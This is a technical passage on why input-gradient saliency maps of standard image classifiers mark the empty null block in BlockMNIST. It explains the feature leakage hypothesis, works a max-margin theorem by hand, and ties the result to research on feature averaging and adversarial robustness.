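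Both checks concern the predicted class. Suppose the logit for "0" falls from 12 to 10 when the null block is blacked out. The prediction is still "0" as long as the logit for "1" stays below 10. The input gradient is a derivative of the logit, so it can reflect an influence that doesn't change the prediction. Occlusion maps from the same study also mark the null block, which suggests that its content shifts the score somewhat. But people mostly read saliency maps to learn what decided a prediction, and the checks are good evidence that the null block didn't decide these predictions.

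### What the maps show

Testing Assumption (A) on BlockMNIST means checking whether the gradient is larger in the digit's block than in the null block. Shah and colleagues computed gradient maps for MLPs and ResNet18s. For standard models of both kinds, the maps highlighted both blocks, as all 40 printed examples show. For adversarially trained models, the maps highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. These models were trained against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2 for the ResNet18 and 4 for the MLP.

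Anyone who took the standard models' maps at face value would wrongly conclude that the square with the diagonals, the null block, was highly relevant. Shah and colleagues make this point, but concede that the marks seem natural in hindsight because they reflect how the score would respond to changes in that block.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) both report marks in the null block when using Integrated Gradients on standard models with over 99% accuracy.

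### Counting top-ranked pixels in the null block

Example pictures can be unrepresentative, so Shah and colleagues also measured the effect over the whole test set. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, took the top fraction $k$, and computed the share of those pixels that lay in the null block. If $A_k(x)$ is the set of top-ranked pixels in image $x$ and $N(x)$ is the set of pixels in its null block, the share is

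$$s_k(x) = \frac{|A_k(x) \cap N(x)|}{|A_k(x)|}.$$

They then averaged $s_k$ over all test images.

A BlockMNIST image has 1,568 pixels, so the top 10% is about 157 pixels. If 47 of these are in the null block, the null block's share is 30%. A map that doesn't distinguish the two blocks has a share of about 50% at every $k$. A map that always ranks the digit's block first has a share of zero until $k$ reaches 50%, when all of that block's pixels have been included. Its share then rises to 50% at $k$ = 100%, as it must for every map. As with DiffROAR, small values of $k$ are the useful ones.

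At many values of $k$, a much larger share of the top-ranked pixels fell in the null block for standard MLPs and ResNet18s than for adversarially trained ones. This comparison involves no retraining or pixel deletion, so it avoids the objections to DiffROAR about class information in the mask and the shape of the removed area.

The share depends only on how the pixels rank by gradient size, so it can understate or overstate the gradient in the null block. If every gradient in the digit's block had size 1.0 and every gradient in the null block had size 0.9, the share would be zero for $k$ up to 50%, though the two blocks would look almost equally bright. If instead only 100 pixels have a sizeable gradient and all of them lie on the digit, the other 57 pixels of the top 10% must have negligible gradients, and some of them may be in the null block. The maps and the share are therefore more convincing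 together than either would be alone.

### The feature leakage hypothesis

Input gradients could highlight the null block for several reasons. A standard network might respond to any edge, including the lines of the square. Its gradients might be noisy everywhere. Or the network might respond to that half of the image because digits appear there in other images.

Shah and colleagues proposed the last of these and called it the feature leakage hypothesis. It holds that when the deciding feature's location varies across images, a standard model's input gradient marks where the feature is in the given image and also where it is in other images of the dataset. On this account, if a digit is at the bottom of an image, the gradient also marks the top half because other images have their digit there.

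This explanation, unlike the others, predicts that gradients should not mark the null block if the digit never moves. To test this, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST-Top, which has the same kinds of block but always puts the digit on top and the null block underneath. In standard MLPs and ResNet18s trained on it, the gradients marked the digit and not the null block. The share of top-ranked pixels in the null block was much lower than for standard models trained on BlockMNIST.

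This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because little differs between the two experiments except whether the lower half of the frame ever holds a digit. The null block has the same lines, so if edges alone caused the marks, the marks would still be there. The ResNet18 has the same pooling and striding, so noise from downsampling should be as strong as before. Both networks had standard training, so the difference can't come from adversarial training. Comparing standard and adversarially trained models is much less informative about the cause, because adversarial training changes the function a network learns in many ways.

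BlockMNIST-Top is also an easier task, since the network has to classify digits in only one position. Perhaps harder tasks produce messier gradients, which would spill into the null block whether or not digits ever appear there. A three-block version could test this by placing the digit in either of two blocks and never in the third. If leakage is the cause, the gradients should mark the empty block that sometimes holds the digit but not the block that never does, whereas if task difficulty is the cause, they should mark both. Shah and colleagues didn't build such images, but they did construct a ten-coordinate dataset with this structure and prove a theorem about it. The results on that dataset fit the leakage hypothesis.

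The signal in BlockMNIST-Top is in the top half of every image, so a network could produce a good map by marking that half every time. A good map there does not show that a standard model's gradient explains single predictions. Only BlockMNIST tests whether the gradient can pick out the signal in a particular image, and it does poorly on that test.

### Translation invariance

The BlockMNIST-Top result suggests that these ResNet18s do not recognise digits equally well at every position, although people often assume that convolutional networks do because they apply the same filters everywhere. If these networks did, one trained on digits at the top would also respond to digits at the bottom, and its gradient should be large at the bottom even though no training image had a digit there.

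Shah and colleagues answer that this invariance fails near the edges of an image. A unit in the last layer of a ResNet has a large receptive field, the area of the input that can affect it. In BlockMNIST the digit is always close to the top or bottom edge, so the receptive field extends past the border, and the border's effect on the filters reveals the digit's position. They cite earlier work showing that convolutional networks use absolute location in this way.

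Models trained on BlockMNIST-Top classified digits at the top with 100% accuracy. When the digit was at the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop shows that these networks learned almost nothing usable about digits in the lower half, which fits the dark null block. It doesn't prove that the lower half has no influence, since a network can respond strongly to an area and still get the answer wrong. MLPs, which have separate weights for every pixel and so are not translation-invariant, gave the same result.

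### Other digits and the starting weights

Zeros and ones are unusually easy to tell apart because a zero is hollow and a one usually has ink in the middle, so a few central pixels are nearly enough. Gradients might behave differently when the whole shape matters. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiments with 2 against 4, 3 against 7, and all ten digits as separate classes. Each time, the standard models' maps marked both blocks, while the adversarially trained models' maps marked only the digit. For 3 against 7, the adversarial training limited the change to each pixel (to 0.15) instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the result doesn't depend on one type of adversarial training.

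In all three variants, fixing the digit at the top again removed the marks from the null block. The ten-class version also suggests that difficulty alone doesn't make gradients messy. Telling ten digits apart is harder than telling a 0 from a 1, but the maps stayed clean as long as the digit didn't move.

Random starting weights are another possible explanation. Shah and colleagues tested for leftovers of the initialisation on the four ordinary image datasets but not on BlockMNIST. The BlockMNIST-Top control fills most of that gap, because its networks also started from random weights and their null blocks came out dark.

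In the MLP, the training loss changes a first-layer weight only if the pixel attached to it is nonzero in some training image. The black parts of the null block are black in every BlockMNIST-Top image. If black is coded as zero, the weights attached to those pixels keep their starting values, except for any shrinkage from weight decay. Any effect of leftover starting weights would therefore be clearest at those pixels, but the map isn't visibly brighter there.

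### Noise on a letter

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) ran a related test with a result that looks more favourable to standard models. Each image contained an MNIST digit and the same letter "A", placed randomly above or below the digit. The letter is a distractor, a part of the input that carries no information about the label. They trained one ResNet18 in the standard way and another on adversarial perturbations. Then they added random noise of several strengths to the digit alone or the letter alone, and compared how much each network's output changed.

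The standard ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained ResNet18.

For weak noise, this test measures something close to what a saliency map displays. Let $u$ be noise that affects only block $S$, with independent values of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\nabla_S f$ be the part of the input gradient inside that block. To first order, the output changes by $\nabla_S f \cdot u$, so the expected squared change is

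$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big] \approx \sigma^2\, \|\nabla_S f(x)\|^2 .$$

The test thus compares the overall size of the gradient in the two blocks. If that size is 3 for the digit and 2 for the letter, noise on the digit moves the output one and a half times as much as noise on the letter, so the network is more sensitive to the signal. The saliency map would still be fairly bright on the letter.

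The two studies are compatible, because Shah and colleagues claim that a standard model's gradient marks both the digit and the null block, not that it marks them equally. The letter experiment suggests that leakage in a real ResNet18 is only partial, whereas in their theorem the gradient is exactly as large in the empty places as at the signal. The gradient is therefore of some help to a person who only wants to know which of two areas matters more. It's little help to someone reading a single map without knowing where the signal is, because a moderately bright patch could be a weaker piece of evidence that the network used or a place where it used nothing.

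The letter experiment doesn't show where the remaining sensitivity comes from. Srinivas and colleagues had no version with the digit always in the same place, so the response to noise on the letter could come from leakage or from a general sensitivity to noise. The first-order formula also doesn't hold under stronger noise, so those results are weaker evidence about the gradient at the original image.

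### From two blocks to photographs

Even though its images are artificial, BlockMNIST is a counterexample to any general claim that the brightest pixels of a saliency map are the ones behind the prediction. The networks are almost perfectly accurate and their predictions hold when the null block is removed, yet their gradients mark that block.

It is unclear how often leakage occurs in photographs. BlockMNIST has two possible positions, which makes leakage easy to see as a second bright area. In a collection of photographs, a dog's head might appear almost anywhere in the frame. Every position would be task-relevant, and leakage would spread a little brightness over the whole image. The result might look like the grainy maps that standard models produce, but pooling and striding also create grain, so the graininess doesn't identify the cause. The later reproductions don't resolve the question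 for photographs because they also used BlockMNIST.

Nor can one always divide a photograph into signal and distractor. Srinivas and colleagues define the division with a mask $m(x)$ that selects the signal pixels. The remaining pixels must be statistically independent of the label,

$$p\big(x \odot (1 - m) \mid y\big) = p\big(x \odot (1 - m)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask must be as small as this condition allows. BlockMNIST meets the condition by design. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a large and varied dataset may not, because its backgrounds often correlate with the classes. If a dataset mixes ordinary scenes with pictures of deep space, a black sky is informative, and no part of the image can count as a pure distractor. The boats of the earlier example have the same problem, since water is a real clue to the label, and a map that marks it may be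 quite right about the network.

An empty part of an image can also be informative. A benchmark called *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses small block shapes, a "T" for one class and an "L" for the other. In its simplest version, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also uses, the T is always near the top left and the L near the bottom right. *EXACT* (2024), a platform built on this benchmark, counts both corners as correct answers for every image, because a missing L is as informative as a present T. A gradient that marks the empty corner is correct by that standard. On BlockMNIST, a similar map counts as leakage, because a missing digit at the bottom shows only that the digit is at the top, not whether it is a 0 or a 1. Real photographs probably contain both situations, and a saliency map doesn't show which one produced a bright patch.

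A network can also use background pixels that carry no label information by themselves. Suppose one pixel records signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + n$, and another records only the noise, $x_2 = n$. The best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly, and its gradient is as large at $x_2$ as at $x_1$. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. In *XAI-TRIS*, maps were noisier for images with correlated backgrounds, and the paper's explanation is that attribution methods have trouble separating suppressors from the signal. BlockMNIST can't test this case because its null block never varies and so has no noise to cancel.

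An earlier result conflicts with the leakage hypothesis. On Yona and Greenfeld's images of two randomly placed photographs, the plain gradient marked only the photograph that determined the label, whereas under the hypothesis it should have marked both. Their networks and images differ from those of Shah and colleagues, so it's hard to say why the results disagree. To test whether leakage also occurs with photographs, one could compute the share of top-ranked pixels on such images, once with the label-determining photograph placed randomly and once with it fixed.

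## Why would an accurate network respond to places where the signal is absent?

Responding to the null block doesn't help a network classify a given BlockMNIST image, but the digit is in that position in about half of the other images, and the network has to classify them all with the same weights. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea for the block data from the first section, where a pattern $yu^*$ is in a random block of the first half and the rest of the input is faint noise. Research on adversarial robustness has since reached a similar conclusion about what gradient descent learns.

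### An infinitely wide network

The theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in the limit where the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Instead of listing the units, one can then describe the network by a probability distribution $\nu$ over them. Each unit has an outgoing weight $w$, a vector of incoming weights $r$ and a bias $b$, and the network's score is an average over units:

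$$f(\nu, x) = \mathbb{E}_{(w,r,b)\sim\nu}\big[\,w \max(0,\; r\cdot x + b)\,\big].$$

A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1, so the product $y f(\nu, x)$, the correct score, is positive whenever the prediction is right. Training minimises the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(\nu, x)})$.

This loss never reaches zero. Even when the network classifies every example correctly, larger weights still lower the loss, so the weights keep growing. Almost all of the remaining loss then comes from the examples with the smallest correct score, which is called the margin. Training therefore favours weights that give a large margin for their size. Chizat and Bach made this precise for infinitely wide networks, and Shah and colleagues build on their result. If gradient descent converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier:

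$$\nu^* = \arg\max_{\nu}\; \min_{(x,y)}\; y f(\nu, x).$$

Here each unit's parameters $(w, r, b)$ must form a vector of Euclidean length 1. Without that limit, scaling up the weights could increase the margin indefinitely.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues applies when the noise level $\eta$ is below $1/(10d)$, where $d$ is the number of blocks. It states that there is a max-margin classifier whose input gradient has the same nonzero size on all $d/2$ task-relevant blocks and is exactly zero on the $d/2$ noise blocks. This holds for every input, wherever its signal is.

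The theorem uses the gradient of the loss. In a network with a single score, this equals the score's gradient multiplied by a number, so both gradients rank the blocks the same way.

On this data, the gradient perfectly separates blocks that sometimes hold the signal from blocks that never do, but it doesn't show which block holds the signal in a given input. Shah and colleagues compare the noise blocks to the null block of BlockMNIST, though an empty task-relevant block seems closer to the null block.

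### Five positions by hand

The smallest useful case has ten blocks of one coordinate each, no noise, and $u^* = 1$. Every input in this five-position dataset has a single +1 or −1 somewhere in its first five coordinates and zeros everywhere else. The sign is the label. There are only ten different inputs, one of which is

$$x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0,\; 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), \qquad y = +1.$$

The max-margin classifier from the proof has two kinds of unit, and each makes up half of the network:

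| Unit | Outgoing weight | Weight on each of the first five coordinates | Weight on each of the last five | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $1/\sqrt2$ | $1/\sqrt{12}$ | 0 | $1/\sqrt{12}$ |
| Negative | $-1/\sqrt2$ | $-1/\sqrt{12}$ | 0 | $1/\sqrt{12}$ |

The squares in each row add up to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac5{12} + \tfrac1{12} = 1$, as they should.

For the input above, the positive unit receives $1/\sqrt{12} + 1/\sqrt{12} = 2/\sqrt{12}$. The negative unit receives $-1/\sqrt{12} + 1/\sqrt{12} = 0$ and adds nothing. The score is

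$$f(x) = \frac12 \cdot \frac1{\sqrt2} \cdot \frac2{\sqrt{12}} = \frac1{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.204.$$

Moving the +1 to any of the other four positions leaves the score at 0.204, and replacing it with −1 changes the score to −0.204. The network therefore classifies all ten inputs correctly, each with a margin of 0.204.

The positive unit is on, so it contributes $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{\sqrt2} \cdot \tfrac1{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.102$ to the gradient at each of the first five coordinates and zero at the rest. The negative unit is exactly at the kink of its ReLU, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. Most software sets the slope there to 0, which leaves the gradient at 0.102. With a slope of 1, the negative unit would add another 0.102 at each of the same five coordinates. Either way, the gradient is as large at the four empty positions as at the signal.

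Whenever the first five coordinates add up to a number between −1 and 1, this network's score is $0.204\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5)$. So despite its ReLUs, the network behaves like a linear model on the data. Its score is a longer version of the sum $x_1 + x_2$ from the first section and has the same problem.

Shah and colleagues also trained real networks on this dataset. A standard MLP with 10,000 hidden units classified every test input correctly. Its gradients were about equally large at all five positions and negligible at the other five. A linear model's gradients followed the same pattern.

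### Why sharing units gives a larger margin

An obvious alternative is to give each position its own units. Shah and colleagues write down such a network in a conjecture about adversarial training. For each position $i$ it has two units, with weights

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\; \tfrac{3}{\sqrt{20}}\,e_i,\; -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\; -\tfrac{3}{\sqrt{20}}\,e_i,\; -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\Big),$$

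where $e_i$ has a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. These units also have length 1. The negative biases keep a unit off unless its own position holds the signal with the right sign, so only one of the ten units is on for any input. The gradient then marks the signal and nothing else.

This network classifies all ten inputs correctly too. But its score is an average over ten units of which nine are off, so the margin is only

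$$\frac1{10} \cdot \frac1{\sqrt2} \cdot \Big(\frac3{\sqrt{20}} - \frac1{\sqrt{20}}\Big) \approx 0.032,$$

less than a sixth of 0.204. The comparison is a little unfair, because these biases suit a network that must withstand perturbations, which standard training doesn't require. Raising the biases to just below zero brings the margin close to 0.05, still only a quarter of what the shared units achieve.

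| Network | Bias | Margin | Where the gradient is nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own units for each position | $-1/\sqrt{20}$ | 0.032 | The signal |
| Own units for each position | Just below 0 | Just under 0.05 | The signal |
| Two shared units | 0 | 0.112 | All five positions |
| Two shared units | $1/\sqrt{12}$ | 0.204 | All five positions |

Spreading a unit's incoming weights over five coordinates, without changing the length of the weight vector, makes each weight smaller by a factor of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$. But a unit shared this way is useful for five of the ten inputs instead of one, so the network divides its capacity between two units rather than ten, which multiplies the score by 5. The net gain is a factor of $\sqrt5$, which raises the margin from 0.05 to 0.112.

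The bias provides the rest of the gain. A positive bias raises the positive unit's response to all five of its inputs, so increasing it helps more than increasing any single weight. This works only until the bias equals the weights, at $1/\sqrt{12}$, because beyond that the negative unit would also switch on and cancel any further gain. This is why one unit always ends up exactly at its kink.

### The proof

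The proof shows that no network does better than 0.204 by finding an upper limit on the margin. A network's margin is its smallest correct score on the ten inputs, so it can't exceed the network's average correct score over them. That average is itself an average over the network's units, so it can't exceed the average score of the best possible single unit. This limit applies to every network.

Finding the best unit takes a few steps, shown here for a positive outgoing weight:

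1. Weights on the last five coordinates never meet a nonzero input, so they only use up length and should be zero.
2. If one of the first five weights is negative, the unit responds to that position with the wrong sign. Flipping the weight raises the average.
3. If the five weights differ, replacing the largest and the smallest with their average doesn't lower the average correct score, but it shortens the weight vector. For example, (3, 1) has length 3.16 and (2, 2) has length 2.83. Scaling the unit back up to length 1 then raises the score.
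4. With five equal weights, the best bias equals the common weight. A negative bias does worse, with an average of at most 0.112.

The result is the positive unit from the table, or the negative unit if the outgoing weight is negative. Each contributes 0.408 on five inputs and nothing on the other five, an average of 0.204. The two-unit network reaches this maximum, so it has the largest possible margin. Feature leakage in this model comes from step 3, because equal weights on all positions give equal gradients on all positions.

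The full proof does the same with noise, using the noisiest versions of the inputs. The solution has the same form with a slightly smaller bias. (Some constants in the published proof are off by a factor of two or so, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

### DiffROAR on the five-position dataset

The five-position dataset is small enough that we can also calculate the scores DiffROAR, the retraining test on photographs, would give a map with complete leakage. Shah and colleagues did not publish this calculation, so the scores below come from counting by hand.

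Suppose a ranking puts the five task-relevant positions first, in random order, and the five noise positions last. If we keep 10% of the coordinates, we keep one. The top-ranked coordinate holds the signal in one input out of five. A retrained network classifies those inputs correctly and is right half the time on the others, which are all zeros, so its accuracy is $0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 60\%$. The bottom-ranked coordinate is always zero, so keeping it instead gives 50% accuracy, and DiffROAR is +10 points.

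An exact ranking puts the signal first and orders the rest at random. Its top coordinate gives 100% accuracy and its bottom one gives 50%, for a score of +50.

| Coordinates kept | Leaking ranking | Exact ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10 | +50 |
| 30% | +30 | +50 |
| 50% | +50 | +50 |
| 70% | +30 | +50 |
| 90% | +10 | +50 |

The mask can't distort these scores because it sets removed coordinates to zero, the value that empty coordinates already have. A retrained network therefore can't distinguish removed coordinates from empty ones.

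As in the earlier block example, leakage can lower the score but doesn't make it negative. Even a ranking that put the signal below all four empty positions would score zero at 10%, because the top and bottom coordinates would be equally useless. Shah and colleagues write that leakage helps explain violations of Assumption (A). That seems right for BlockMNIST, but the negative scores on photographs must also have another cause.

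### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 guarantees only that some max-margin classifier leaks, but the proof shows that on the five-position dataset they all do. Any unit other than the two in the table has a lower average, so a network that used it would fall short of 0.204. With noise, the published theorem guarantees only that a leaking max-margin classifier exists.

It also assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training converges. The experiment with 10,000 units suggests that neither assumption matters much for this dataset.

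A more serious limit is that a linear model can solve the task by adding up the first five coordinates, which is essentially what the max-margin network does. If the network had to treat positions differently, for example because the same pattern meant +1 in one place and −1 in another, equal weights on every position would fail. The theorem would not show whether the network still responded to empty positions in that case.

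BlockMNIST is closer to the simple case than it looks, because adding up pixels with fixed weights easily separates zeros from ones. A network could apply the same weights to both halves of the image and still be accurate, since the null block would add the same amount every time. Its gradient would then mark both halves. It is unknown whether the ResNet18s learned anything like this. No work up to 2026 appears to extend Theorem 1 itself to deeper networks or to data that a linear model can't separate.

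### Clusters instead of positions

Researchers who study adversarial examples have analysed a similar choice between shared and specialised units. Their data consist of $k$ clusters of points in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$ and point in nearly perpendicular directions. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, so a class contains several features, and each example shows one of them. The class "boat", for instance, might include sails and hulls.

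In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) first constructed a network with one unit per cluster. Unit $j$ has incoming weights $4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of −2, so its total input is $4 - 2 = 2$ at the centre of its own cluster and about −2 at the centre of any other. Almost every example switches on exactly one unit. Flipping the prediction for such an example takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$, which is as robust as any classifier can be on this data, up to a constant factor.

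They then proved that training doesn't find this network or anything equally robust. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), a two-layer ReLU network approaches an accurate but much more fragile solution once its training loss is low enough. If each class has a fair share of the clusters, a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips nearly every prediction. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already shown this for individual training points in nearly perpendicular directions.

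In this literature, Frei and colleagues come closest to describing feature leakage. Near a given example, the trained networks remain sensitive to the directions of all $k$ clusters, much as a linear classifier would be, while the constructed network is sensitive to the direction of only one. The result holds at any width. It requires training to reach only a stationary point of the margin problem, not the largest possible margin, and a stationary point is all that theory guarantees for networks of finite width. Like Theorem 1, though, the result concerns data that a linear model can almost always classify correctly.

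### Feature averaging

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that in the fragile networks, the incoming weights of each ReLU unit end up pointing along the average of all the cluster centres in one class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for a slightly simpler network and named the tendency "feature averaging".

Their network has two layers, and gradient descent trains only the first. Half of the units have a fixed positive outgoing weight and half a fixed negative one. Write $J_+$ for the clusters of the positive class. The main theorem states that, after enough steps, the incoming weights of every positive unit are very nearly

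$$w \approx \lambda \sum_{j \in J_+} \frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

with the same number $\lambda$ for every unit, and likewise for the negative units. The network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ defeat it almost every time, although a network that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ exists.

The proof follows training step by step, so it shows how the averaging comes about:

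1. The weights start out tiny. After the first step of gradient descent, every positive unit is on for every positive training example.
2. Each later step adds a multiple of each of those examples to the unit's weights. The multiple is larger for examples that the network fits badly.
3. The network fits all the examples about equally well throughout, so the multiples stay nearly equal, and every cluster contributes about the same amount.

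No step pushes a unit towards one cluster at the expense of the others. The units that start out different all end up with the same average.

A network with averaged weights is fragile because it adds up small changes to every feature. Suppose there are $k$ clusters, half in each class, and an example lies at the centre of a positive cluster. An attacker can subtract a small amount of every positive centre and add the same amount of every negative centre. Changing each feature by $1/k$ of its length is enough to reach the decision boundary. The $k$ changes are perpendicular, so their combined length is $\sqrt k \cdot \sqrt d / k = \sqrt{d/k}$. With $d = 3072$ and $k = 10$, as in the synthetic experiments of Li and colleagues, this is about 17.5, compared with 55.4 for the length of one feature, $\sqrt d$.

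Those experiments agree with the theorem well outside the range it covers. The proof requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters would suggest billions of dimensions, but averaging appeared with only 3,072. It persisted when the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 50,000, and when the centres had unequal lengths or were not quite perpendicular. However, it depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights, so it may not apply to ordinary image networks, which are often trained with neither.

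Li and colleagues also looked for averaging in CIFAR-10. They merged the ten classes into two groups of five, took a pre-trained ResNet18, and replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network. They defined each original class's feature as the average output of the ResNet's second-to-last layer. After training on the two merged labels, each unit's weights were about equally aligned with all five features of its group.

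### Finer-grained labels

If the labels don't distinguish the clusters, a network can be accurate without distinguishing them. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict each example's cluster, then combined its outputs into the original two classes. They proved that in this setup gradient descent gives each unit the direction of a single cluster, and that the combined classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible.

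Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. The same paper describes a network that classifies every cluster correctly but is still fragile, because each of its units mixes its own cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. Gradient descent does not find that network. The bias of training therefore leads to a fragile solution with two labels and a robust one with $k$ labels.

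When the small network was trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels, each unit aligned mainly with its own class. ResNet18s trained from scratch with ten labels were more accurate under attack than those trained with two, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The two MNIST labels were odd and even. On the synthetic data, adversarial training with two labels also separated the features, but less completely than finer labels did.

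### From robustness to saliency maps

None of these papers on clusters tests saliency maps, so any connection with feature leakage is an inference, though a straightforward one for the averaged network. A positive example turns on all the positive units, and each adds its weights to the gradient. The gradient therefore contains every feature of the positive class equally, including those the example lacks. If each feature occupied its own part of the image, the saliency map would mark all of those parts.

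The cluster theorems do not exactly fit the five-position dataset. They require inputs that are nearly perpendicular, but in this dataset +1 and −1 can occupy the same position, so the ten inputs include pairs that point in opposite directions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the features are directions in a hidden layer and have no particular location in the image. Averaging them would make a network fragile, but its gradient map would not necessarily mark the wrong pixels.

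By the same reasoning, finer labels should give more specific gradients, since the logit for each cluster would depend on that cluster's direction alone. But for BlockMNIST, finer labels would have to include the digit's position, as in "zero at the top" or "one at the bottom", and that position is what people want the saliency map to reveal.

### Activation functions and optimisers

Averaging also depends on the shape of the activation function. Min and Vidal proposed replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version,

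$$\frac{\max(0,\, w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU when $p = 1$. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A unit that points at the average of several features is at a wide angle to each of them, so its output shrinks.

The five-position dataset shows when this is enough to give specialised units the larger margin. A shared unit's weights have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$ with each input. Without biases, one unit per position and sign gives a margin of 0.05 for any $p$. Two shared units give 0.112 at $p = 1$, exactly 0.05 at $p = 2$, and 0.022 at $p = 3$, so specialised units have the larger margin once $p$ exceeds 2. This hand calculation covers only margins, but the same threshold appears in a theorem about training. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal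 GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that for $p > 2$, with small starting weights and tight clusters, gradient flow finds a nearly optimally robust classifier without adversarial examples. In their experiment with 20 clusters, training did not produce such a classifier in ordinary ReLU networks with two and four layers or in a network with tanh activations.

The optimiser may also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. On synthetic clusters, a two-layer ReLU network learned a linear classifier when trained by gradient descent, and a nonlinear one closer to the best possible when trained with Adam. If leakage comes from networks behaving too much like linear models, Adam might reduce it. Shah and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent by default for their image classifiers, and there seems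 to be no published comparison of BlockMNIST saliency maps under the two optimisers.

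## Why do adversarially trained networks give more specific gradients?

In standard training, a network's sensitivity to the empty positions of an input causes no errors, because those positions stay empty. Adversarial training puts small misleading values there, so the sensitivity leads to errors.

The derivative gives a rough measure of the cost. If each coordinate may move by up to $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation pushes every coordinate in the direction that hurts, and to first order the correct score falls by

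$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A network with equal gradients at five positions therefore loses five times as much as one with the same gradient at the signal alone.

### The five-position dataset under attack

The two-unit network favored by standard training computes a score equal to 0.204 times the sum of the first five coordinates. A perturbation can lower each of those coordinates by $\epsilon$, which reduces the score of a class +1 input to $0.204\,(1 - 5\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, the input $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ can become $(-0.2, -0.2, 0.8, -0.2, -0.2)$, which sums to zero. At any larger $\epsilon$, this perturbation makes the network misclassify the input.

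The alternative network, with its own pair of units for each position, has an incoming weight of $3/\sqrt{20}$ and a bias of $-1/\sqrt{20}$. A unit therefore stays off until its coordinate passes 1/3 with the right sign. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ the signal can fall to 0.7 and the empty positions to −0.3, but none of the units at the empty positions switches on. The correct score in the worst case is

$$\frac{1}{10\sqrt{40}} \times \begin{cases} 2 - 3\epsilon & \text{if } \epsilon \le 1/3,\\ 6 - 15\epsilon & \text{if } 1/3 \le \epsilon \le 2/3. \end{cases}$$

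Above 1/3 the score falls faster, because the four empty positions start to count against the signal. It reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.4$.

### Conjecture 1 and Lemma 1

Shah and colleagues start from a result that adversarial training also leads to a max-margin classifier, if it converges and always finds the worst perturbation. The margin here is the smallest correct score over all permitted perturbations of the data. They couldn't work out this classifier even for the five-position dataset. They conjecture, without proof, that it is the network with separate units for each position when the perturbation budget is "close to 0.5" per coordinate (Conjecture 1).

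The proof of Lemma 1 shows that, for every input in the dataset, only the signal has a nonzero gradient in that network. So a network with these weights doesn't leak, but only the conjecture connects those weights to adversarial training.

The conjecture can't be right as printed. With a budget of 0.45, the worst-case score of the proposed network is negative, so it misclassifies some perturbed inputs. A better network of the same form exists for any budget below 0.5. It sets the bias to $-\epsilon$ times the incoming weight, which is just enough to keep the other units off. Its margin is

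$$\frac{1}{20} \cdot \frac{1 - 2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}}.$$

The published weights fit this pattern exactly at $\epsilon = 1/3$. For a budget near 0.5, they should be about $2/\sqrt{10}$, with a bias of $-1/\sqrt{10}$. No classifier can withstand a budget of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn an input with +1 in one position and an input with −1 in another into the same input, with 0.5 in the first position and −0.5 in the second.

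The table gives the worst-case scores, calculated by hand from the weights.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Two shared units | Published weights | Bias matched to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.204 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | Wrong | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 0.35 | Wrong | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 0.4 | Wrong | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.45 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.005 |

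The mistake looks like a slip in the constants and doesn't invalidate the idea. Lemma 1 still holds for the corrected weights because only one unit is on for each input. The corrected network has not yet been proven to have the largest possible margin.

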